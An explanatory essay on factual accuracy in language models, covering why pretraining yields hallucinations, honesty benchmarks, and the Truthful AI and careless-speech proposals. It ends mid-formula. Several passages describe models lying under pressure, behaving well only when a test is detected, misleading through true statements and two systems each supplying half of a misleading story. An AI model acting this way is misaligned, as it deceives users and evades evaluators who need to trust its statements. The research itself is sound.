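# Holding Language Models to Factual Standards, and How Established Facts Could Be Governed

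## What it means to hold a language model to the facts

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models that their makers have adapted to answer questions, and people now use them like search engines and encyclopedias to look up laws, symptoms and dates. Some of the answers are false. Holding a model to the facts means setting a standard of accuracy for its answers and making someone responsible for deciding whether they meet it. Test designers, courts, regulators and providers (the companies that develop models or offer them to the public) already do versions of this, but they do not all define accuracy the same way.

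### How a fluent answer comes to be false

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Providers build models in two stages, as Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Later training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, makes the model more likely to follow instructions and be helpful.

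Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false, so the same mechanism produces both accurate statements and invented ones. Sharpton and colleagues stress that a made-up reference reads as smoothly as a real one. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

Errors in the training text explain part of this, but only part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to falsehoods even if every training document is correct. Their proof goes through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates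 errors then has a floor:

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_sort is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

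A language model often cannot get a birthday right, because birthdays follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell, because spelling does follow patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to learning from photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs this way, but no number of photographs will teach it a pet's birthday. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on the error rate in an idealised case. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

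The theorem is about pretrained models, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain in this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training has partly failed because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

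### Four properties of an answer

Kalai's own birthday supplies a good example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the date, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. (The problem is not confined to researchers' examples: the privacy group noyb, in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), took a wrong date of birth to the Austrian data-protection authority. The public figure concerned was the activist Max Schrems, as Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024).)

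The most obvious fault in the three dates is that they are false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system will therefore state falsehoods when its beliefs are false.

Philosophers dispute whether a program has beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided the dispute in *The MASK Benchmark*, which uses a standard set of test questions (a benchmark) to check whether a model's answers are consistent. They asked a model a neutral question several times and treated a steady answer as its belief. They also raised the same matter in a setting that rewarded a falsehood, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and counted a lie when the model's output contradicted its steady answer. None of the leading models whose results they chart was plainly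 honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies, because a model can give the right birthday when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure.

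DeepSeek gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so by the MASK rules it has no belief about the date and has not lied. By the definition in *Truthful AI* it was not honest either, because it asserted something it did not believe. The City of Amsterdam uses "honesty" to mean that a model acknowledges what it cannot or should not answer. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, scored more than 30 models in Dutch for the city. GPT-5 scored highest on factuality (0.76) and lowest on this kind of honesty (0.14), though the testers had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning. Anyone who reads that a model is "honest" therefore needs to know which of these meanings the test used.

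An answer is grounded if a document supports it. If a web page wrongly gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, a model that repeated the date would give a grounded but false answer. A lucky guess, at odds of 1 in 365, would be true but ungrounded. Some theoretical work defines hallucination by grounding alone. *Innovation* (2026) explains the consequences for an influential framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, and Wikipedia's mistakes count as facts. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) similarly argue that what developers call "ground truth" is often only what the training text repeats most, which makes models "incidental truth tellers".

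Many assistants now use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The model then has a source for its answer, but it can misread a page, and the page can be wrong. In Sharpton and colleagues' view, retrieval therefore changes where checking is needed but does not remove the need for it.

Longer answers are also harder to check because one sentence can be partly right. "Adam Kalai, born on 3 July, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001" contains a false date, a correct university and a correct year. Evaluators therefore split answers into atomic claims, single statements that they can check one at a time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this with 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions in Japanese. A claim separated from its answer can lose the context that gave it its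 meaning. Some of the automated checkers in that study did far worse when they had to judge a claim within its answer.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over many answers. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model with no information about a person's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, but if it then states one of those dates as fact, it will nearly always be wrong. Good calibration therefore helps the reader only if the model's wording reflects its uncertainty, as in "I don't know" or, if it has enough information, "sometime in autumn". Training after pretraining can also make calibration worse. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was closely calibrated after pretraining and less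 so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What makes a fact established

Kalai could check the birthday answers himself, but few facts have such an obvious authority. Wachter and colleagues observe that removing every falsehood before a model's release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth, and they doubt that anyone could assemble one. But societies do have institutions that check claims. An established fact is a claim that has passed a recognised checking procedure and stays open to correction by that procedure.

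Most facts in an American trial need evidence, but Federal Rule of Evidence 201, which the University of Iowa reprints in *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)*, lets a judge accept a fact without any if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute". The fact must be generally known in the court's territory or easy to determine from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Tennessee Courts' *Rule 201*, the state's version, gives a party who asks in time the right to be heard on the judge's decision. In federal criminal trials in the western United States, the Ninth Circuit's standard instruction, *2.4 Judicial Notice*, has the judge tell jurors that they may accept the fact as true but do not have to.

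Scientific journals send a manuscript to other specialists before publishing it. Editors are accountable for the decision, authors put their names to the work, and the journal corrects or retracts it if it later proves unsound. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) treats this openness to challenge as part of what gives expert judgement its authority. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google add in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that human experts also have career incentives to be truthful and face penalties for dishonesty. A model has no career to lose, which is one reason proposals for accountability focus on its provider.

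Statistical offices use published methods. One of the MASK test items is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The Census Bureau calculates this official figure from a household survey, using a fixed definition of poverty. It also publishes a supplemental measure, which uses a different definition and gives a lower figure for the same year. Both figures are established, each under its own definition. Newsrooms work faster and less formally. A reporter finds sources, an editor decides whether they are sufficient, and the paper prints a correction if they were not. Encyclopedias mostly rely on the others, since their editors ask for published sources and revise an entry when better ones appear.

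All of these procedures fail at times. Referees pass bad papers, and newspapers print errors. But a reader who finds a mistake in a paper or newspaper knows who made it and where to complain, and neither is obvious with a chatbot's answer.

### Which facts a standard can bind

Settled facts are the easiest to enforce. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models produce fallacious arguments, sorts 80 claims into true, consensus opinion, genuinely contested and false. Its true claims include the opening of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, the depth of Lake Baikal and the human causes of global warming. Many people deny the last of these, so classing it as true requires a judgement that loud dissent alone does not make a matter contested. Marchal and colleagues likewise want models to recognise a firm scientific consensus despite a vocal fringe.

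When experts disagree, a standard can require a model to describe the disagreement accurately, but it cannot fairly require the model to say who is right. An accurate description includes the reason for the disagreement, such as missing data or different interpretations of the same data. Someone has to decide which questions count as contested, and that decision may matter more than the verdict on any single answer.

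Some facts, such as the income limit for a public benefit, change over time, so an answer that was once correct can become wrong. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, discusses a question about Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025 as 41% of the federal poverty level. This was wrong, although 41% was right for Iowa, had been right for Oklahoma in 2018, and matched a 2022 Oklahoma limit under another way of counting income. Feng therefore counts an answer as correct only if it equals the value that the rules set for the exact combination of quantity, jurisdiction, date and legal definition.

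The evaluator's choice of records also affects how errors are explained. Feng compared nine models' wrong answers about Medicaid with other states' current limits, and 58.6% of the errors looked like confusion with another state. After Feng added older limits and other figures for the state in question, the share that pointed only to other states fell to 33.1%. The answers were wrong either way, but a regulator who wanted to fault a provider for out-of-date information would need to know which explanation was right. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* deals with part of the problem by tying each verdict to a reference date and stating which sources count as evidence, though its verdicts can still go out of date.

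Whether Oklahoma's limit is too low is a value judgement, so no court, journal or statistical office can establish the answer in the sense above. A standard of factual accuracy can apply only to the figures a model cites to support a view.

Evans and colleagues warn that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, even for settled facts, and that every mechanism for deciding will make errors. An official arbiter could fall under political control or entrench the beliefs of its time. The system for judging a model therefore needs as much scrutiny as the model itself. The main questions are what the standard is, who judges, what the remedy is, and who can challenge the judge.

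In the birthday example, the standard might require the model to match the civil register, or only to abstain when it has no consistent answer. A test designer, a data-protection authority or a court might judge whether it did, and the remedy might be a lower score, a correction, a fine or damages. The right to contest the verdict might belong to the provider, the person whose birthday it is, both, or nobody.

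## Two proposals for a duty of truthfulness

Two groups of researchers, both based mainly at Oxford, have tried to say what a general standard would require and who would apply it. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Evans and colleagues sketched institutions that would judge AI systems' statements. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues searched European law for a duty of truthfulness that already binds providers, found very little, and proposed a new one.

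### Why negligence takes the place of lying

Laws against falsehood often require an intention to deceive, proof of harm, or both. These requirements are hard to apply to AI systems. Suppose a publisher trains a model to write headlines and rewards it for clicks. If some false headlines attract more readers, training makes the model write similar ones more often. The publisher never asked for falsehoods, though it would probably notice them in time and have little reason to stop them. A court might find that nobody meant to deceive. Evans and colleagues would still call these headlines lies, because they define an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

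Requiring models to be honest, in the sense of stating only what they believe, would not reliably stop them from misleading people. A developer who wanted a deceptive product could build one so opaque that no inspector could tell what it believed. A large system with many parts might mislead people even if no part contradicted its own beliefs, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson whose colleagues have withheld the facts. Training could even encourage self-deception. If a model is rewarded for stating a falsehood and penalized for contradicting its beliefs, it can gain the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood.

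The proposal therefore checks statements against the facts rather than against the system's beliefs. Inspectors do not always know what is false, so the standard covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It excludes errors that no AI of the system's day could have spotted, since penalising those would be unfair. A breach is called a "negligent suspected-falsehood", usually shortened to "negligent falsehood", and means a statement that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the field and on how confidently the statement is worded, and it should fall as the technology improves. A system can almost always meet the standard by declining to answer.

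Few people could follow this rule, but Evans and colleagues think that AI systems eventually could and that enforcement would be easier. A provider can log every statement its system makes, whereas doing this to a person would be intolerable surveillance. Checking whether a statement is true is also usually easier than tracing whom it harmed.

### Judging a single statement

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light. But the hats block only UVB, and most of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground is UVA. The example is used to illustrate one step of the procedure, but the whole procedure applies to it.

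A customer complains, and an adjudicator retrieves the recorded conversation. The adjudicator must first settle what the sentence meant, giving each reading a weight according to how likely a listener is to adopt it. Suppose nine customers in ten would take "ultraviolet" to mean all of it, and one in ten would think only of the rays that cause most sunburn, which are mainly UVB. The adjudicator then has a laboratory test the fabric, hears the seller's side and gives each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1. If the common reading gets 0.05 and the rarer one 0.9, the statement scores

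0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135

With a pass mark of 0.3, the statement is unacceptably likely to be false.

To find the falsehood negligent, the adjudicator still has to show that the AI system could have known better, given the information it had or should have had. One method is to put other sales systems in the same position. If almost all of them give a more accurate answer, or say that they don't know, the hat seller was negligent. This method fails if every hat-selling system exaggerates because exaggeration sells hats. The alternative is a panel of benchmark systems that sell nothing and only score statements for accuracy. Suppose the manufacturer's product sheet lists UVB protection and nothing else. Benchmark systems with access to the sheet might give the claim's two readings 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.26 overall. Both totals are below 0.3, so the claim is a negligent falsehood. If the sheet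 instead reported a respectable laboratory's mistaken finding that the fabric stops everything, the benchmark systems might score the claim at 0.9, which would make it just as false but not negligent.

The comparison does not take into account this particular hat seller's ability, because companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak models. If the shop withheld the product sheet from its own system, it would be blamed for the falsehood much as if the system had been given it. In other cases, the developer would be to blame if the model was poor at keeping to the truth, and the business that deployed the model would be to blame if that business's instructions caused the falsehood. Penalties would rise steeply with severity, and the adjudicator could reverse them if the claim later turned out to be true.

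A full inquiry into every sentence would cost too much, so Evans and colleagues suggest that cheap software should screen statements by predicting what such an inquiry would find. Expert panels or juries would review only the uncertain cases and those for which somebody was willing to pay.

### Judging a whole system

Adjudicators act after a customer has heard the falsehood. The proposal adds certifiers, who would examine a system before release. A certifier could measure how often the system states negligent falsehoods across a representative set of conversations. A simple average of accuracy scores would treat a flat lie too leniently, so the authors suggest counting each claim as

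(1 − accuracy)^a

where a larger a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. With a = 1, two half-truths of accuracy 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. With a = 3, it takes eight. Measuring a rare fault is expensive, however. If a system goes wrong once in a thousand answers, the certifier needs thousands of conversations to estimate the rate. Software would have to conduct many of them, and a model might be truthful with the software and not with real customers.

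A certifier can also search for the worst case. No one could promise that a model will never state a negligent falsehood on any input, but a certifier might require that it never lies to cover an earlier mistake. The certifier would test this by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the hat blocks UVA, or whether an independent auditor would call the last answer misleading. The paper calls this method truthfulness amplification. If errors on different questions are at least partly independent, a set of consistent answers deserves more trust than any one of them.

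A certificate is worth little if the company then deploys a different system, or one that behaves well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions. Users cannot inspect a model that runs on a company's servers, so they would depend on occasional audits and on the threat that a cheating company would lose its certificate.

The paper leaves open who would do this work. The candidates are new agencies, existing standards bodies, departments within app stores and decentralised groups modelled on Wikipedia. Standards could be voluntary, with a badge for certified products, or mandatory across an app store, an industry or a country.

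### Benefits, costs and capture

The main benefit would be justified trust. People who cannot tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones must either believe them all and be deceived by some, or doubt them all and lose the use of the true ones. If buyers could rely on a used-car dealer's AI system, its assurance that a car is good might save a sale that suspicion would have prevented. Evans and colleagues suggest that such gains might reach tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. They took a small fraction of consultants' forecasts for AI as a whole, so the figure is little more than a guess about scale.

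Some falsehoods are useful, and a strict standard would forbid them. Fiction is easy to allow, since the system can say that it is telling a story. White lies and undercover police work are harder. For these, the paper proposes that systems consistently refuse to comment on private matters and that the standard allow narrow exceptions, for example under a court order. It also acknowledges that greater trust could make the remaining errors more damaging, because people would rely more on each answer.

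They worry most that a political faction might take over the judging body. The faction could appoint sympathetic adjudicators to rule on a disputed topic. Later rulings might then follow the precedents they set, or rely on AI judges that the same body had approved, so the first errors would last for decades. Controls on AI speech could also spread to people, for instance if everyone had to have an AI assistant vouch for their statements.

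The main safeguard is a wide freedom to dissent. A system could not claim without qualification that minimum wages never reduce employment, but it could express that view if it acknowledged that the evidence is disputed. It could even claim that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees, or state a view while warning that the official adjudicator would probably call it false. Adjudicators would have to base their decisions on evidence, not precedent. These rules are sensible for an honest institution, but they protect better against honest error than against capture, because a faction that controlled the adjudicators could also change the rules.

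### Truth or credibility

A deeper objection is that even an honest certifier has no direct access to the truth. It can check only whether a statement agrees with its experts, reference works and benchmark systems, so it measures credibility. Developers will train models to pass the test, and wherever the certifier is mistaken, the models will learn to repeat the mistake. The danger is greatest with beliefs that nearly everyone holds and would hate to give up, because a certifier that contradicted them would face public outrage. A model that must also be consistent would then have to state more falsehoods to support the first.

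The account that Kalai and colleagues give of why models guess suggests that tests do shape models in this way.

Models could also learn to mislead in ways that the certifier does not count. If the hat seller may no longer make its false claim about ultraviolet light, it might instead tell a pale customer that people with very fair skin love this hat. That may be true, but the customer will still infer the false claim. Two systems could also each supply half of a misleading story without either stating a falsehood. If a truthfulness badge made buyers less wary just as the persuasion became subtler, they might be worse off than with an obvious liar.

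The penalties can also be criticized because they depend on how plainly false a statement is, not on how much damage it does. A company could therefore be fined as much for a mistake that earned it nothing as for a lie that earned it millions. Fines large enough to deter the lie might make ordinary products unprofitable.

Evans and colleagues concede the premise, which is why their full definition includes the word "suspected". Their best reply to the problem of misleading truths is amplification. The pale customer can ask whether the hat blocks UVA, and a certified system must then either answer truthfully or refuse, and a refusal ought to arouse suspicion. This helps customers who think to ask, but it may not help the others, and a system with enough information about its customers could make misleading remarks only to people who never ask.

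In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), a public question session with several of the paper's authors, a participant asked whether the paper might lead politicians and executives to press AI systems into believing falsehoods or lying about their beliefs, and how to weigh the downsides of greater trust. One author agreed that the danger was real, but put the burden of proof on anyone who would leave a problem unsolved for fear of complacency. Another argument was that repeated deception by AI would probably bring regulation anyway, so it was better to study the options early. Nobody in the session had a specific regulation to recommend.

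No one has run the experiment needed to settle this, which would compare how much certified and uncertified systems mislead people overall, through true statements as well as false ones. Until someone does, the objection justifies at least a more modest label. Certifiers can say that a system passed particular tests on particular topics, but they should not call it truthful.

The objection also gets stronger as models improve, because the scheme requires evaluators to understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge. That was nearly always possible in 2021, when a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question. This is no longer a safe assumption, and certifiers would increasingly have to rely on other AI systems already shown to be truthful.

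Having several competing judges and letting developers choose whether to take part could limit the harm from a mistaken or captured judge. A certifier could then withhold its badge but could not ban a statement, and users who distrusted one certifier could look for another's badge. Evans and colleagues see merit in more than one evaluator. They also discuss a regulatory market, in which a government sets mandatory standards and licenses private firms to compete at enforcing them.

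Competition among evaluators also gives interest groups more chances to capture one of them, and it lets developers choose the most lenient. The companies most inclined to deceive have the least reason to volunteer for evaluation. The authors also doubt that customer demand would be enough, because people cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they never detect, and much of the benefit of a trustworthy system goes to people who did not buy it. They draw a comparison with corruption, which markets have not eliminated even though customers dislike it. Voluntary competition is therefore a better defence against censorship than against deception.

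### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors that only an expert would notice than about lies. They call the problem careless speech, meaning plausible, confident model output that contains inaccuracies or misleading references and whose harm builds up over time. Their detailed definition covers answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as fact. Such an answer is careless if it contains an error or an invention, draws on a single school of thought, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, lacks references, or misreports the sources it cites.

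Two of their examples date from 2023. ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for one of the authors. When the authors asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, it gave a scandal as the reason, although Johnson had never been indicted. The chatbot linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and had mixed up the two men.

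The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech "bullshit" when the speaker cares only about its effect on the listener. Wachter and colleagues think the term would fit a raw language model, but not a product that its provider has trained partly for accuracy. They call the product's speech careless because the provider has made some effort to make it accurate, but not enough. The carelessness is the provider's, because a model cannot be careful or careless.

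A single error, such as a wrong birthplace, may hurt nobody, but the authors worry about millions of them entering websites, encyclopedias and the training text of later models. Their example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by replacing English words one at a time and keeping the English sentence structure. When the authors asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it produced something like English in a comic accent. They present this as an error passing from a trusted source into a model, which is plausible, but they did not trace it through the training data.

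The definition of careless speech is very broad. A survey of philosophy in which every sentence is true could qualify if it mentioned only Western thinkers. The paper acknowledges that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer qualifies. This is a serious weakness in a legal standard, because providers facing penalties need to know beforehand what the law forbids.

### Where European law already requires accuracy

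European law contains many duties to be accurate, but they belong to particular professions, institutions and transactions. The main ones in the survey by Wachter and colleagues are these:

| Area | Existing duty | Why it mostly misses chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Free expression | A speaker may have to prove a statement that damages someone's reputation | The right also protects incorrect statements, and careless speech seldom injures one identifiable person |
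| Press | Journalists must try in good faith to give accurate information | A provider would first have to count as a journalist |
| Advertising | Advertisers must describe goods accurately and not mislead consumers | A general-purpose chatbot is not an advertisement |
| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | The laws cover particular institutions |
| Research | Codes of conduct require honesty and respect for evidence | The main European codes are not binding, and would fit a company's laboratory better than its products |
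| Education | States must ensure objective and pluralistic teaching | National governments control curricula, and a chatbot provider is not obviously a school |

Much of the survey concerns human rights, which mainly bind governments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they carry out EU law. A state may therefore have to protect access to accurate news, but a citizen can rarely use the Charter against a company. The EU's highest court has allowed some exceptions under the freedom to conduct a business. Governments may restrict that freedom in the public interest, for example to protect health. The authors think a legislature could justify a duty of truthfulness in the same way, though it would first have to show that careless speech is a comparable danger.

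The law already requires the hat seller to describe its goods accurately, whether a person or a language model writes the description. But if the same customer asks a general-purpose chatbot whether straw hats stop UVA, none of the duties in the table clearly covers the answer. Wachter and colleagues think the rules for archives and libraries are the best template for filling this gap, because people use chatbots to look things up.

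The EU's newer technology laws only partly address false output from language models. The AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as some of those used in employment or criminal justice, and general-purpose models do not fall into that class by default. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not require true output. Under product liability law, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not simply for being misinformed. A proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have required claimants to prove a fault, a link from the fault to the output, and a link from the output to the damage. The Digital Services Act mainly covers services that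 carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates its own.

The closest precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. In 2011 the chairman of a food-supplement company sued Google because it suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed his name. Two lower courts ruled against him, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that the suggestions had infringed his rights. The court reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, even though the software draws on other people's searches, and that Google, not a third party, had produced the suggestions. Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but once it knew of an unlawful one it had to prevent similar infringements in future.

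Wachter and colleagues think courts could apply this reasoning to language models, and a Munich court has since ruled on a false statement by an AI system. However, the autocomplete judgment protects reputation, so it would not cover a wrong date for a battle. It also lets the provider wait for a complaint, which careless speech rarely provokes because most readers do not notice the error.

### A duty to minimise careless speech

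Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would bind providers of both general-purpose and specialised models. Providers would have to bring their models closer to the facts and draw on diverse, representative sources, instead of favouring whatever the training text repeats most. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they had done so. They would also consult local groups on contentious topics, and the public would take part in decisions about training and about the limits on what a model will discuss. Wachter and colleagues welcome OpenAI's grants for experiments in democratic input as a first step, but they do not want providers alone to oversee the process, or any single body, public or private, to be the arbiter of truth.

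Public participation suits some of these decisions better than others. A citizens' panel can sensibly discuss which traditions an answer about philosophy should include, but how much UVA passes through a hat has to be measured. The authors themselves reject the idea that truth is whatever the majority believes, but they do not explain how a provider should tell which questions need public consultation and which need laboratory tests.

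The two proposals would treat the wrong birthplace differently. Under the scheme of Evans and colleagues, an adjudicator would ask whether comparable systems would have given the right place or said they did not know. If so, the answer was a negligent falsehood, and the provider could face a penalty or lose its certificate. Wachter and colleagues would call the answer careless regardless of what other models do, because it was wrong and showed no doubt. But they do not describe a tribunal for individual answers, an accuracy threshold or a scale of penalties. They mainly want the provider to change how it designs and accounts for its models, although they think liability law is the most stringent way to enforce this.

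By contrast, the one-sided survey of philosophy contains no false statement, so an adjudicator would have nothing to penalise, but the duty to minimise careless speech is meant to cover such an answer. Evans and colleagues define more clearly what the standard is and who would judge it, but their proposal leaves out a good deal of misleading speech. Neither paper spells out a right for the person whose birthplace was misstated to have it corrected.

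### What providers promise

Providers have also written their own rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and has revised it repeatedly since 2024. Under the 2025 versions, a model should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately leaving out something that would change their understanding. It should also express uncertainty where that matters. The Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

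Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should not tell even white lies or create false impressions through technically true statements, a rule that would cover the hat seller's remark about fair-skinned customers. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic describes it as close to one.

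Both companies therefore promise more about misleading truths than the negligence standard would demand. But their central promise is honesty, which Evans and colleagues decided against using as the only standard because outsiders have trouble checking what a system believes. A model that "believed" the wrong birthplace would not have broken a rule against lying by stating it.

Outsiders can test whether a model keeps to these rules and publish its failures, but they can do little else. Each company writes its own rules, trains its models to follow them and can change them when it chooses. Neither document gives users an independent body to complain to or sets a penalty for breaking the rules. The companies also tell users not to rely on the answers. Wachter and colleagues collected such notices, including one in use by May 2024 that warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes and advised people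 to consider checking important information.

A published promise might still have some legal force. EU consumer law forbids misleading advertising, so a provider that sold its model as honest while knowing it was not might be held liable for the claim. This would regulate the model's answers only indirectly, through the advertising. The autocomplete case suggests that a warning notice might not be a complete defence, since the court gave weight to what users expect even if they know how the suggestions are generated. Large customers have more leverage because they can require accuracy in their contracts, as the US government has begun to do with its "truth-seeking" rule for the language models it buys.

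## Testing whether a model knows what it does not know

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but most tests that companies use to compare models score both as zero, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule under which answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is confident enough. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions, already uses a simple version of this rule. A regulator who wants a numerical accuracy standard could start from the same rule, provided that models respond to it.

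### How sorting errors become false statements

A single unknown birthday shows how the theorem on pretraining turns sorting mistakes into false statements. Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, and the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and the theorem counts a date as valid only if its probability exceeds 1/364. No date does, so the sorter rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates and mistaken about the true one. True and false statements each make up half of the pile, so it sorts half of the pile wrongly. The floor is then

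2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364

or 99.7%. (The last term, δ, is zero because no date passes the cut-off.) The model actually generates a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If a false date is sorted as valid, the model must give it a fairly high probability, so it generates that date fairly often. If the true date is sorted as invalid, the model gives it too little probability, and most of the rest goes to wrong dates because nearly all the alternatives are wrong. The model could avoid giving a wrong date by saying "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to say that only about as often as the training text does.

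Counting the facts that appear exactly once in a training text gives an estimate of how many facts it lacks. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If someone deletes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the text no longer gives that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next birthday question has about a 20% chance of being about someone the text does not cover. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues build their proof on it. The people who appear once are used only for this estimate, so the expected errors fall mainly on people who never appear in the text.

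The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. With s = 0.2, m = 364, δ = 0 and a billion examples, the floor is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%, so the simple rule that a fifth of facts seen once means a fifth of answers wrong needs a very large text. The researchers also prove that a well-calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in the billion-example case, so the floor cannot be much too low.

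It is only a lower bound, and models also make mistakes on facts that appear often. Language models have been notorious for inventing references, even though authors list their publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Other errors come from how models process text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted one D.

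### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that has no idea when Kalai's birthday is has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses a date and no chance if it abstains. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a poor guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that were prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so a model could score lower for admitting ignorance than for hallucinating.

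On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues instructed both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test was due to guessing less often rather than knowing less.

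Companies use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces guessing may appear to make a model worse. This plausibly explains why hallucination persists, and companies do publish these scores when they release models. But the analysis establishes only that the incentive exists, and doesn't measure how much of current models' guessing it explains.

### A score that depends on confidence

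Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

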